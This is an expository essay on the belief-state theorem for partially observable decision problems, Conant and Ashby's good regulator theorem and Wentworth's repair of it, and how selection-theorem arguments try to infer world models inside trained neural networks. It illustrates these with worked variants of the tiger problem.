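# How the Belief-State Theorem Is Used in Selection-Theorem Arguments about Trained AI

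## What the belief-state theorem proves, and the six steps from it to a claim about a trained system

The belief-state theorem is a result in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems towards a goal. It applies to an agent that can see only part of the world it acts in, such as a robot with poor sensors or a technician who has to judge a machine's condition from the quality of its output. Such an agent can act as well as possible while keeping track only of how probable each possible state of the world is, given everything it has seen and done. Control theorists had versions of this result by the 1960s.

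More recently, writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, have used the theorem or close relatives of it to argue about the inside of systems that people train rather than design. They argue, roughly, that training pushes a system towards the best possible behaviour, that such behaviour involves keeping track of what the system cannot see, and that a well-trained system will therefore contain a world model, an internal structure from which one could predict how its environment behaves. If this is right, researchers who examine the inside of a trained system have something definite to look for. But the argument needs a good deal more than the theorem, and going through the theorem itself is the easiest way to see how much more.

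### Acting on partial information

The formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by three finite sets and three functions. The sets are the world states S, the actions A and the observations Ω. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent observes o when action a has brought the world to s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

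The agent never sees s, only the observations. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability, at each step, that the game continues.

All the agent has to work with is its history, meaning every observation and action so far. Histories are unwieldy. With two possible observations there are already 1,024 different records of ten observations, and a rule for acting (a policy) has in principle to name an action for each. The belief state boils the record down. For each state s it holds b(s), the probability that the world is now in s given the history. After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces b with a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

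b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to give the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the observation o is in that state, and dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with probability one third for each. Each step moves it in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. After it steps east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second step east, the last square has a probability of about 0.74, even though the robot has observed only that it is not at the goal.

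A single best guess could not replace the belief, because it leaves out how certain the robot is. A robot that is certain it is on the fourth floor should probably continue its errand, while one that only thinks the fourth floor is likelier than the seventh may do better to go and read a sign.

### Why the belief is enough

The theorem is that some optimal policy chooses its actions based on the belief alone. Kaelbling and colleagues trace the idea to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) and the operations research that followed. The proof works backwards from the last time step.

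Suppose the agent has one action left. Its expected reward for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which involves the history only through b, so b settles the best last action. Now give the agent two actions. Again b fixes the expected reward of the first one. Together b and a fix the probability of each observation that might follow, and the Bayes formula then fixes the belief that each would produce. What that belief is worth with one action to go is the number from the first stage. Nothing else from the past comes in anywhere, and the same reasoning goes through for three steps, or four, or t:

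Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

Vₜ(b) is the most that an agent with belief b can expect to earn in t steps. The discount makes later steps count for less and less, so the result also holds for infinitely many steps.

This replaces a problem whose state is hidden with one whose state is b, which the agent always knows because it computes b itself. Kaelbling and colleagues call the new problem a belief MDP, a Markov decision process (the fully observed kind) whose states are beliefs. Reward in the new problem depends on the agent's beliefs, but the agent can't get more of it by being too optimistic, because the update uses the true T and O, so the beliefs match the real frequencies of the states.

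The theorem also depends on the agent having the right T, O and starting probabilities, which it needs to update its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world throughout, and leave the question of how an agent might acquire one to other work. A smaller condition is that if the game has a known end, the agent has to track the time remaining as well as its belief.

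Statisticians call a summary like b a sufficient statistic, a function of the data that loses nothing needed for the purpose at hand. A sufficient statistic need not be small or necessary. The lecture notes *Problems with Partial Information*, which prove the theorem along the lines above, point out that the full history is itself a sufficient statistic and that the belief may take up more room than the history. If the hidden state is a real number, the belief is an entire probability curve, which is infinite-dimensional, while the history after k steps of real-valued readings and controls is a list of 2k + 1 numbers. The belief saves space when a few parameters describe it. For example, if the curve is always a bell curve, the agent need only store its mean and variance.

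With a finite number of steps left, Vₜ as a function of b consists of finitely many linear pieces. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, credit this result in part to Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). Each piece covers a region of beliefs, and a single plan of action is best throughout that region. An agent that starts in the region can follow the plan, reacting to observations without updating a belief.

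### The tiger problem

The standard example has two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door with the reward gives the agent 10, and opening the tiger's door gives it −100. The agent can also listen, which gives it −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game starts again. According to *POMDP Example Domains*, a collection of test problems, Cassandra and colleagues used a discount of 0.75 in their 1994 paper, and a later version uses 0.95. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), on planning with language models, specifies the same game with a discount of 0.95.

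The belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls heard on the left and on the right. One growl on the left moves the probability of "tiger on the left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second moves it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), which is about 0.97. A growl on the right then moves it back to 0.85.

| Difference in growls | Belief in the likelier side | Expected payoff of opening the other door |
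|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The best policy for the endless game is a threshold on the belief, as *Convex Is Back* (2025), a study of deep learning methods for belief MDPs, describes it: listen until the probability that the tiger is behind one of the doors is low enough, then open that door. With these payoffs the threshold falls between a difference of one and a difference of two. Write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for what the game is worth to the agent at each difference. Then

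V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀

where 0.745 is the chance that a second growl agrees with the first. The solution is V₀ ≈ 19.4. An agent that waits for a difference of three gets about 16.3. One that never opens a door gets −20, and one that opens after a single growl gets −74, since the tiger is there 15% of the time. At a difference of two, listening once more is worth about 24.4 and opening is worth 25.1, so the agent should open.

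To play this way, the agent needs a counter with five settings that tracks growls on the left minus growls on the right. The agent opens the right-hand door at +2 and the left-hand door at −2, then resets the counter to zero. Kaelbling and colleagues automatically extract such a controller from the belief MDP and call it a plan graph. It has a few nodes, each with an action attached, and arrows that tell the agent which node to move to after each observation. The agent tracks only the current node, and the graph contains no probabilities. Cassandra and colleagues remark that with such graphs the state estimator, which computes beliefs, is "no longer necessary" for choosing actions optimally.

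Anyone who knows how reliable the growls are can still convert the counter into the belief and back. At a difference of d, the belief is 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵈ), where 3/17 is 0.15 divided by 0.85. But the counter doesn't record that reliability. If the growls were right only 65% of the time, a reading of +2 would mean a belief of about 0.78 instead of 0.97. Kaelbling and colleagues try this case and find that the best controller needs a lead of five growls before it opens a door, and so needs a larger graph.

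### Two changes to the tiger problem

Small alterations to the game loosen the tie between optimal play and beliefs, in different ways.

In the first variant of the tiger problem, opening the wrong door gives a reward of 9 instead of −100. Opening a door at random now earns 9.5 per turn on average, which totals 190 at a discount factor of 0.95. Knowing the tiger's position would add only half a point per opening, while listening loses a full point and uses up a turn. The agent should therefore open a door every turn without listening, and it needs no memory to do so. Its belief is 0.5 at every decision, and always opening the left door is optimal.

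The other change restores the penalty to 100 and adds a coin under a cloth, heads or tails, which nobody ever turns over. Each time the agent listens, it also glimpses the coin, and the glimpse is correct 85% of the time. Nothing in the game depends on the coin. The world now has four states, so the belief consists of four probabilities. Suppose two agents have each heard one growl on the left, but one glimpsed heads and the other tails. The first gives probability 0.7225 to "tiger left, heads" and 0.1275 to "tiger left, tails"; for the second, these two figures are reversed. Their beliefs differ, but the difference doesn't matter to any decision, now or later. The old counter ignores the coin and still earns 19.4, the most any agent can earn.

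The theorem proves that optimal behaviour *can be implemented with beliefs*. An engineer who knows the world's T and O can always build an optimal agent from an estimator that updates b and a rule that turns b into actions. This is easily confused with the claim that an optimal agent *must contain beliefs*, so that anyone who opened it up would find b in some form. That is false as a general claim, and the coin is a counterexample. The plain tiger game is less clear, because the counter holds no probabilities but each of its five settings corresponds to exactly one belief.

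### Six steps

A selection theorem is a result about what kind of agent, or what internal structure, a selection process such as training will favour across a broad class of environments. The name comes from a research programme that the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. To get from the belief-state theorem to a selection theorem about beliefs, and from there to a statement about some particular trained system, an argument has to make six claims:

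1. Some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief.
2. The trained system is optimal, or nearly so.
3. Its choices depend on the belief alone.
4. Its memory keeps apart histories that lead to different beliefs.
5. Its memory merges histories that lead to the same belief.
6. Its memory holds the belief in a form that an observer can read off, and the system uses it.

Only step 1 of the six is the theorem, which is that a certain policy exists for a known world. The theorem doesn't involve training, and it puts no limit on memory, meaning whatever internal state carries the past into the system's present output. Kaelbling and colleagues note that for some POMDPs no finite controller is optimal, and that even some simple examples with two states require unbounded counting. A real system has finite memory, so no amount of training can make it exactly optimal in such a world.

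Step 2 needs training to succeed, which is a lot to ask in general. Cassandra and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that finding the best policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast general method. The worst cases may not matter for a network that only has to do well on particular tasks, and for a toy game one can check whether training succeeded. *Convex Is Back* does this for the tiger problem by computing the optimal policy graphs with a standard solver and measuring how far the trained agents' policies diverge from them. For most tasks that people care about, no such solution is available for comparison. One can know that a system beats other systems, or beats people, without knowing its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible.

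A nearly optimal agent's choices need not depend on its belief alone. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem plays the counter policy, except that it opens a door at random if it hears ten growls without a lead of two. This happens in roughly one round in a thousand, and the agent still earns about 19.2 against the optimal 19.4, a regret of under 1%. But when it opens a door at random, its belief is exactly 0.5, the same as at the start of a round, when it listens.

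So step 3 can fail for a system that is slightly short of optimal, and even for an optimal one if some actions are tied for best. When the reward for opening the wrong door is 9, an agent that alternates between the left and right doors is optimal, but its choices depend on the number of rounds played, which the belief doesn't include. Deriving step 3 from exact optimality requires either a single best action at every belief the agent reaches, as in the original tiger game, or a rule for breaking ties. The training method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that do equally well, might supply that rule. This may be a reasonable argument, but it relies on a claim about training methods that would need its own evidence.

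There are exact results on what a given behavior requires of memory. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, study robots whose internal state changes with each observation and determines the next action. They prove that a memory can support a particular policy if and only if it is in different states after any two observation records to which the policy assigns different actions, and its present state and the new observation together determine its next state.

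Their example is a robot in a zigzag of four cells. It starts in one of the first three without knowing which, and its sensor reports only arrival at the fourth. Moving right, then up, then right always works. The first and last moves are the same, but the robot needs a different memory state for each because what it should do next differs. In this case, each state of the smallest memory that works corresponds to a different set of cells where the robot might be. The memory does track the world, but it has to do so because of the actions the robot must take. Sakcak and colleagues stress that a control task requires telling apart which action to take, whatever the state of the world.

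Step 4 goes further and requires memory to separate histories whenever the *beliefs* differ. This follows from good behaviour only if every difference in belief eventually affects what the agent should do. The hidden coin is one counterexample. Cassandra and colleagues give a less contrived one, a four-by-four grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal in the bottom right-hand corner. The optimal controller has two nodes, "down" and "right", and the agent alternates between them until it reaches the goal. Each time it returns to the "down" node, its belief about where it is has changed. In their corridor of four squares, by contrast, nodes and beliefs match almost one to one, so how closely memory tracks belief depends on the task.

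Giving two different histories the same memory state is called aliasing, and one way to rule out harmful aliasing is to give the agent more tasks. Sakcak and colleagues show that a memory that serves several tasks must preserve every distinction that any of the policies makes. If the agent also plays a second game in which it bets on the coin, it can no longer ignore the coin. A system rewarded in training for predicting every observation, including the glimpses, couldn't ignore it either. The regret theorems of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to establish step 4 for agents with low regret.

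Even then, the system must have no other access to its past. An agent that receives the full transcript of growls on every turn can recount them each time without remembering anything between turns. An agent might also store information in its environment. *POMDP Example Domains* lists a problem about a robot that can mark its environment, and a tiger agent with chalk could keep its tally on a door.

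Step 5 goes in the opposite direction, and it needs a penalty on memory. "Left, right" and "right, left" both bring the belief back to 0.5, but an agent can remember which came first, or even store the entire transcript, and still play perfectly. After ten growls with no door opened, there are 1,024 possible transcripts but only eleven possible differences between the left and right counts, so merging saves a lot of memory. That saving will shape the result only if training favors using less memory, and nothing in the belief-state theorem provides that pressure. Sakcak and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the smallest adequate memory is unique, which is useful to know if a system is under pressure to be small.

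A penalty on memory strong enough to secure step 5 will make step 4 fail wherever the task does not depend on part of the belief. In the tiger game with the coin, for example, the smallest memory that supports the tiger policy is the five-setting counter, which merges all the coin histories. To secure both steps, an argument needs tasks in which every difference in belief matters and a penalty that removes every difference in memory that does not reflect a difference in belief.

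If all of that holds, steps 4 and 5 establish a one-to-one matching between memory states and beliefs. The plain tiger counter has this property, and so do a controller whose five nodes are labeled A to E in no particular order and a network that uses five unrelated patterns of activity as its memory states. Whether an observer could read a probability off any of them depends on the format of the memory. Step 6 therefore needs a premise about format, for instance that training tends to give similar beliefs similar memory states, or that a simple function of the memory gives back the numbers b(s). Optimality does not determine the format, because all of these controllers earn 19.4.

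The second half of step 6, that the system uses the belief, is a separate claim. An agent could keep an accurate running estimate of the coin but choose its actions in the tiger game using only the plain counter. An observer could find that belief in the agent, but it would not explain why the agent opens the door it does.

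## The repaired good regulator theorem and the selection-theorems programme of 2021

Half a century before the selection-theorems programme, two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, argued that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Their result became known as the good regulator theorem. Wentworth repaired the theorem in February 2021, and the gaps in the original proof explain the conditions in his version.

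### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that the two match in structure. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

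In the theorem, S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and a fixed rule turns each pair of S and R into an outcome Z. At an airport, S might be the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R the events in the control tower, and Z whatever then happens. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

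Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes does r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its actions in state s only among actions with the same outcome. Removing that variation leaves the entropy unchanged and gives one action for each state, so the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the state, R = h(S).

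In this theorem, "model" means only that such a function h exists, and any function will do. For example, if the outcome is the difference S − R, the best regulator copies its input, so Z is always zero. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this identity function would count as a model of the system even if the system were very complex.

A constant function also counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definitions. Suppose that one setting of a heating controller, "off", always leaves a house at 5°C, while every other setting gives a temperature that varies with the weather. A controller that stays at "off" is a good regulator because its outcome entropy is zero, and it is a model of the house because its action is a function of the state, even though it ignores the state and leaves the house too cold to live in.

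The proof also lets the regulator respond to S directly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. The "every" in the title is too strong, since Conant and Ashby themselves note that some equally successful regulators are not models. They set these aside as "unnecessarily complex".

### One decision on incomplete data

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator no longer sees the state S. It sees only data X, which may leave S uncertain, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. Its information about S after seeing x is the posterior P(s | x), which is the belief state of a problem with a single decision. As in the last step of the belief-state theorem, the regulator faces the same problem after any two records that give the same posterior. A regulator with no needless variation therefore takes the same action after both, so its action is a function of the posterior.

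This does not determine how the regulator works internally. A regulator could get the same actions from a table that lists an action for each record. Wentworth says explicitly that he has only shown the regulator to be *equivalent* to one that computes a posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether the result would hold for Conant and Ashby's criterion, which is to minimize the entropy of the outcome. A regulator can maximize expected utility separately for each record, but entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. Even if two records each lead to a perfectly predictable outcome, the overall entropy will be above zero if those outcomes differ. So the best action after one record depends on what the regulator does after the others.

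Harwood (2025) settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. If a regulator does r₁ with probability p and r₂ otherwise at one record x, and its policy elsewhere is fixed, the overall distribution of outcomes is pA + (1 − p)B. Here A is the distribution if it always does r₁ at x, and B is the distribution if it always does r₂. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of A and B. If A and B differ, it is strictly greater for any p between 0 and 1, so either p = 0 or p = 1 gives lower entropy than every value in between. The same reasoning covers a regulator that does r₁ after one record and r₂ after another with the same posterior. If the two actions give different distributions of outcomes, switching to one of them for both records lowers the entropy.

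Once unnecessary variation is removed, the action is again a function of the posterior. Harwood's proof also allows chance to affect the outcome after S and R are fixed, which Conant and Ashby's did not. His conclusion about models is modest because the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, and in some set-ups a "good" regulator will ignore its data. One commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates well without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats because the set-up doesn't include time and the regulator never learns the outcome. Harwood, who was interested in the theory of agents, accepted that the theorem describes a toy model and would be of little use to anyone building thermostats.

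### Data now, a choice of game later

In Wentworth's main theorem, the regulator sees data X, stores some information about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. Then Y arrives, and the regulator picks its action from M and Y alone. Y carries no information about the state S, but it determines how the action and the state combine into an outcome. Wentworth describes this as a choice of which game the regulator plays.

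He needs four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal in expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, X and then Y, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so M holds as little information as optimal play allows.
4. Y offers enough different games. Whenever two records give different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best action differs.

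The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that only one policy is optimal. The regulator's *strategy* after a record is the list of what it would do for each value of Y.

Two records lead to the same strategy exactly when they have the same posterior. If their posteriors are the same, the problem is the same after both records for every Y, so the unique optimal policy uses the same strategy. If their posteriors differ, condition 4 ensures that the strategies differ for at least one Y.

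Now bring in the memory. The regulator works out its action from M and Y, so two records with the same M have the same strategy and therefore the same posterior. In the other direction, two records with the same posterior have the same strategy, and a memory that kept them apart would hold information with no effect on any action. Condition 3 excludes that. The result is

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(s | x) = P(s | x′) for every state s.

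### Three posteriors and two prices

For example, suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears one growl on the left (a posterior of 0.85 for "tiger on the left"), one on the right (0.15), or one from each side in either order (0.5), and these four records are equally likely. Later, somebody offers the agent a ticket at price Y that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left. The expected profit from buying is the posterior minus Y.

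| Record | Posterior | Profit from buying at 0.3 | Profit from buying at 0.7 | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.55 | Never buy |
| Left then right, or right then left | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 | Buy at 0.3 only |
| Left | 0.85 | +0.55 | +0.15 | Buy at both |

If the price is always 0.3, the agent needs one bit of memory. It buys at posteriors of both 0.5 and 0.85, so the smallest memory merges them. If the price can also be 0.7, the agent should decline at 0.5 and buy at 0.85, so it needs three memory states, one for each posterior. This memory still merges "left then right" with "right then left", and it holds 1.5 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for the full record.

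Two prices can separate only these three posteriors. If the record can also contain two growls on the left, with a posterior of 0.97, the agent will buy at both prices, just as it does at 0.85. The smallest memory merges the two records unless some ticket costs between 0.85 and 0.97. In this game, condition 4 requires a price between every two neighbouring posteriors, so long runs of growls require a great many prices.

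### Dropping the conditions

The assumption that an agent is exactly optimal matters most when a distinction is rarely useful. If the two prices come up equally often, the best agent earns 0.1375 per offer on average. An agent that keeps only the bit it needs for the price of 0.3 earns about 0.119, or 14% less. But if the price is 0.7 only once in a hundred offers, the same one-bit agent earns less than 0.2% below the best. So knowing only that an agent is within 1% of optimal is not enough to conclude that it distinguishes 0.5 from 0.85.

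The agent needs a posterior only because Y arrives after X. If it knows the price before it hears the growl, it can decide immediately and store only "buy" or "decline".

If memory use carries no penalty, the agent may keep the whole record, and the only part of the result that still holds is that different posteriors get different memory states. If the penalty is too high, the agent may give up optimal play to save memory. Wentworth's third condition rules this out by using memory only to choose among optimal agents, but an actual penalty would usually trade profit against memory. Suppose each bit of memory reduces profit by c and the two prices are equally common. The three-state memory then earns 0.1375 − 1.5c, while an agent with no memory, which always buys at 0.3 and never at 0.7, earns 0.1. Once c exceeds 0.025, the agent does best to keep no memory.

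Ties between best actions can also let one memory state serve for different posteriors. Suppose the prices are 0.3 and 0.5. An agent with a posterior of 0.5 is indifferent to a ticket at 0.5, while one with a posterior of 0.85 should buy it. Their sets of best actions differ, but both include buying, so the two posteriors can share a memory state. Wentworth writes that his conclusion holds without assuming a unique optimum, provided one tracks whole sets of optimal strategies. In this example it holds only if condition 4 is made stricter, to require a game in which the two posteriors have no best action in common.

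*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth's post, addresses the same condition. It argues that a model of the environment is enough for good decisions but more than an agent needs, since the agent only has to know how much utility its options will bring. On this view, it is unsurprising that model-free reinforcement learning works, although the program learns which actions bring reward without learning how the environment works. With a single ticket price the objection is right, because the agent only has to know whether the ticket is worth more than 0.3. With many prices the objection is much weaker, because the expected profits are the posterior minus each price, so an agent that knows them all also knows the posterior. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how varied the agent's tasks are. A comment under the post, evidently Wentworth's since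 it refers to "my own version", agrees with the argument against the original theorem and "at least somewhat" with the argument against the repaired one.

### What counts as a selection theorem

In September 2021 Wentworth made the repaired theorem part of a wider programme. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) asks for the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature gives the kinds of thing it takes in and returns. Wentworth breaks the problem into three questions: what data structures make up the agent, what the inputs and outputs are between those components and between them and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that implements it, such as a brain or a neural network. A selection theorem answers some part of this, and the selection process can be training, natural selection or market competition.

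He counts several older results as selection theorems. The best known are the coherence theorems, under which any agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility if its strategy is not dominated, meaning that no alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. He gives the repaired regulator theorem as an example of filling a "giant gaping hole" in an existing theorem. He expects that good enough selection theorems would get researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment.

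A selection theorem need not mention selection, though. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth allows it to state a property of optima, or of most optima, and leaves the reader to infer that a selection process will reach such an optimum. The coherence theorems, for example, show that an agent that breaks their rules has a dominated strategy, so one expects selection to favour the better strategy, other things being equal.

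The regulator theorem's proof also doesn't model learning or evolution. For a trained system, steps 2 and 5 of the six, optimality and a preference for small memories, still need their own evidence. An advantage of leaving out the process that produces the system is that the theorem holds for any process that meets those two requirements. But most of the doubt about a particular trained network concerns that process, and Wentworth's case for neural networks needs further argument.

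DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer who was otherwise enthusiastic about the programme, thinks that theorems about *agents* may miss systems that matter, such as language models before any fine-tuning. He would rather have theorems about whatever an optimization process produces. This worry applies less to the regulator theorem than to the coherence theorems. The regulator theorem assumes a memory, a later question and a score for the answer, and many systems that nobody would call agents have all three.

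### "An explicit Bayesian world model"

Two days after launching the programme, Wentworth published a list of existing selection theorems, with the repaired regulator theorem at the top. In his summary of the theorem, the system's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model".

The proof establishes only which records share a memory state. In the ticket game, this gives three groups: "right", the two mixed records, and "left". As with the tiger counter, the proof leaves the format of the states open. They could be the three entries in the last column of the table, "never buy", "buy at 0.3 only" and "buy at both". A machine that stores and follows one of those instructions meets all four conditions without containing any probabilities. In his original post, Wentworth concedes that the encoding can be chosen freely, though he also insists that M "definitely has to store exactly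 the posterior".

A small change to the tiger problem shows how much those two remarks differ. If the growls are right 75% of the time instead of 85%, the posteriors become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the best strategies at prices of 0.3 and 0.7 stay the same. The same machine is therefore optimal, with the smallest possible memory, in both cases. As with the tiger counter, the reliability of the growls can't be worked out from the machine alone.

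This gap narrows in Wentworth's favour as the number of games grows. With a ticket on offer at every possible price, the agent stops buying exactly where the price passes its posterior, so the memory and the decision rule together determine the posterior, and the two worlds need different machines. The system as a whole could then fairly be called an encoding of the posterior. Calling it "explicit" would still be wrong, because that word describes a format. "World model" also needs a narrow reading, because the theorem covers a distribution over one hidden variable at one moment and does not show that the system could predict how the world will change or respond to its actions. Wentworth's list also includes the point that the theorem takes the agent's division into parts as given. The theorem justifies calling one of those parts the model, but someone has to find that part first.

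Shimi (2021), in *Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems*, made a related complaint three weeks after the programme began. He argues that existing selection theorems prove only *behavioural* conditions. The coherence theorems show that an agent must act in a certain way, and the regulator theorem shows that it must be able to remember all the relevant data. He thinks alignment researchers would get more from *structural* conditions, for example that the agent has a separate world model with a known interface. Shimi thinks such theorems can only be probabilistic, because any selection process may find an ad hoc agent that performs well without the structure.

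His description fits the half of the proof that shows that different posteriors need different memory states, since any agent that plays every game perfectly has to be able to tell those cases apart. It fits the other half less well, because the theorem excludes an agent that stores the whole record, even though that agent buys exactly the same tickets as one that stores one of three states. This conclusion about the inside of the agent comes directly from the assumption of minimal memory, so anyone who doubts the assumption can't draw any structural conclusion from the theorem. Harwood lists the original theorem, Wentworth's one-decision version and his own as purely behavioural, and leaves the two-stage theorem off the list.

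Wentworth seems not to have contested the point. Shimi thanks him for feedback on a draft, and *Selection Theorems* already lists as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal architecture. In the comments on the regulator post, Wentworth had told a reader who wanted the result turned into a paper that he considered it a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment and not just its "black-box functionality".

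### Beliefs that an observer attributes

A more recent theorem covers every good regulator, without conditions on memory or the variety of games, but it uses a much weaker notion of model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study an agent and an environment that influence each other step by step, with no randomness. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations, called a regulating set, that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

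When the agent is in state m, an observer using the regulating set takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with m. These beliefs are lists of possible states without probabilities. For the beliefs to be consistent, the new list after each action and sensor reading must include every state that the old list and the reading leave possible. It may include more, as if the agent had forgotten something. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs are consistent in this sense exactly when the pair of agent and environment states can never leave the set. It follows that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as holding consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

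The theorem now covers the room thermostat that troubled Harwood's commenter. Suppose the thermostat has two states, and raises the room by one degree per step when heating and lowers it by one when idle. After each change it reads the temperature, and heats if the reading is 20 or less and idles otherwise. Temperatures from 19 to 22 count as good. If the room is at 20 with the heating on, the pair alternates forever between "heating, 20" and "idle, 21". Those two combinations form a regulating set, and under that interpretation a heating thermostat is certain that the room is at 20. But the largest regulating set pairs "heating" with 19, 20 and 21, and "idle" with 20, 21 and 22. Under that interpretation, a heating thermostat is unsure whether the room is at 19, 20 or 21. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the device makes one more correct than the other. Virgo and colleagues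 hold that the model depends partly on the observer, although the patterns in the system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real.

Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and works by staying where it is, so an observer can attribute to it the constant belief that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue and reflect what the detective actually knows. Most systems fall somewhere in between, and the paper offers no measure of where. Without one, a researcher who learned that a trained network "has a model" in this sense would not know what to expect inside it.

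## Applying the repaired theorem to neural network training

Wentworth's repaired theorem applies to a regulator that already meets four conditions and does not cover how such a regulator could arise. In the comments under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader (apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress) sketched how neural network training might produce one.

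A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are its weights, which training sets and which then usually stay fixed. The values that the units take on a particular input are its activations. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. The comment's argument goes like this:

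1. Some subnetworks, or "lottery tickets", make nearly optimal decisions, and training gives them more and more weight until they dominate the network.
2. Information arrives in parts and storing it has a cost, so these subnetworks contain a component that compresses the earlier information and keeps it until the later information comes.
3. The training examples may not make every difference between posteriors matter. But the component will increasingly hold all and only the information that has mattered to performance so far.
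4. A very complex, open-ended task makes a great deal about the world matter.

The commenter concluded that networks trained on such tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". Wentworth replied that the points were basically correct, but that applying the theorem to a particular network takes careful set-up. Whoever applies it has to decide what counts as the system, the regulator, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome, and the answer varies with the architecture. He expected this to be possible for most architectures in use.

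A recurrent network reads its input step by step and passes a fixed-length list of numbers from each step to the next. It fits the theorem almost directly, with that list as the memory M. An image classifier that sees the whole picture at once has no earlier input to remember. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, can look back over the whole text at every step, like the tiger agent that receives the full transcript of growls. One can still treat the activations at one layer as M, but information about the past can then reach the output without passing through M.

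### A model in the weights or a belief in the activations

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, interpreted the theorem differently. In a draft summary that its writer posted under the same article, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, and the later task is to classify new images without going back to the training data. The summary concluded that the weights encode information about the world and so can be thought of as a model of it. Wentworth proposed several changes, including that S should be the thing the network has to predict.

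The commenter's "component" that stores information until it is time to decide sounds more like activations. The tiger problem shows how much the two readings differ.

| | M is the weights | M is the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data X | Growls from past rounds, with the tiger's true position | Growls so far in this round |
| Unknown S | How reliable growls are | Which door the tiger is behind |
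| Later input Y | The growls and ticket price of a new round | A ticket price |
| What decides how X becomes M | Gradient descent | The trained network |

The last row matters most. If M is the activations, the network is the regulator and gradient descent is the process that selects it, as a selection theorem requires. If M is the weights, gradient descent does part of the regulator's job, because it determines what to keep from X. The theorem then applies only if gradient descent is an optimal learner, and it may not be.

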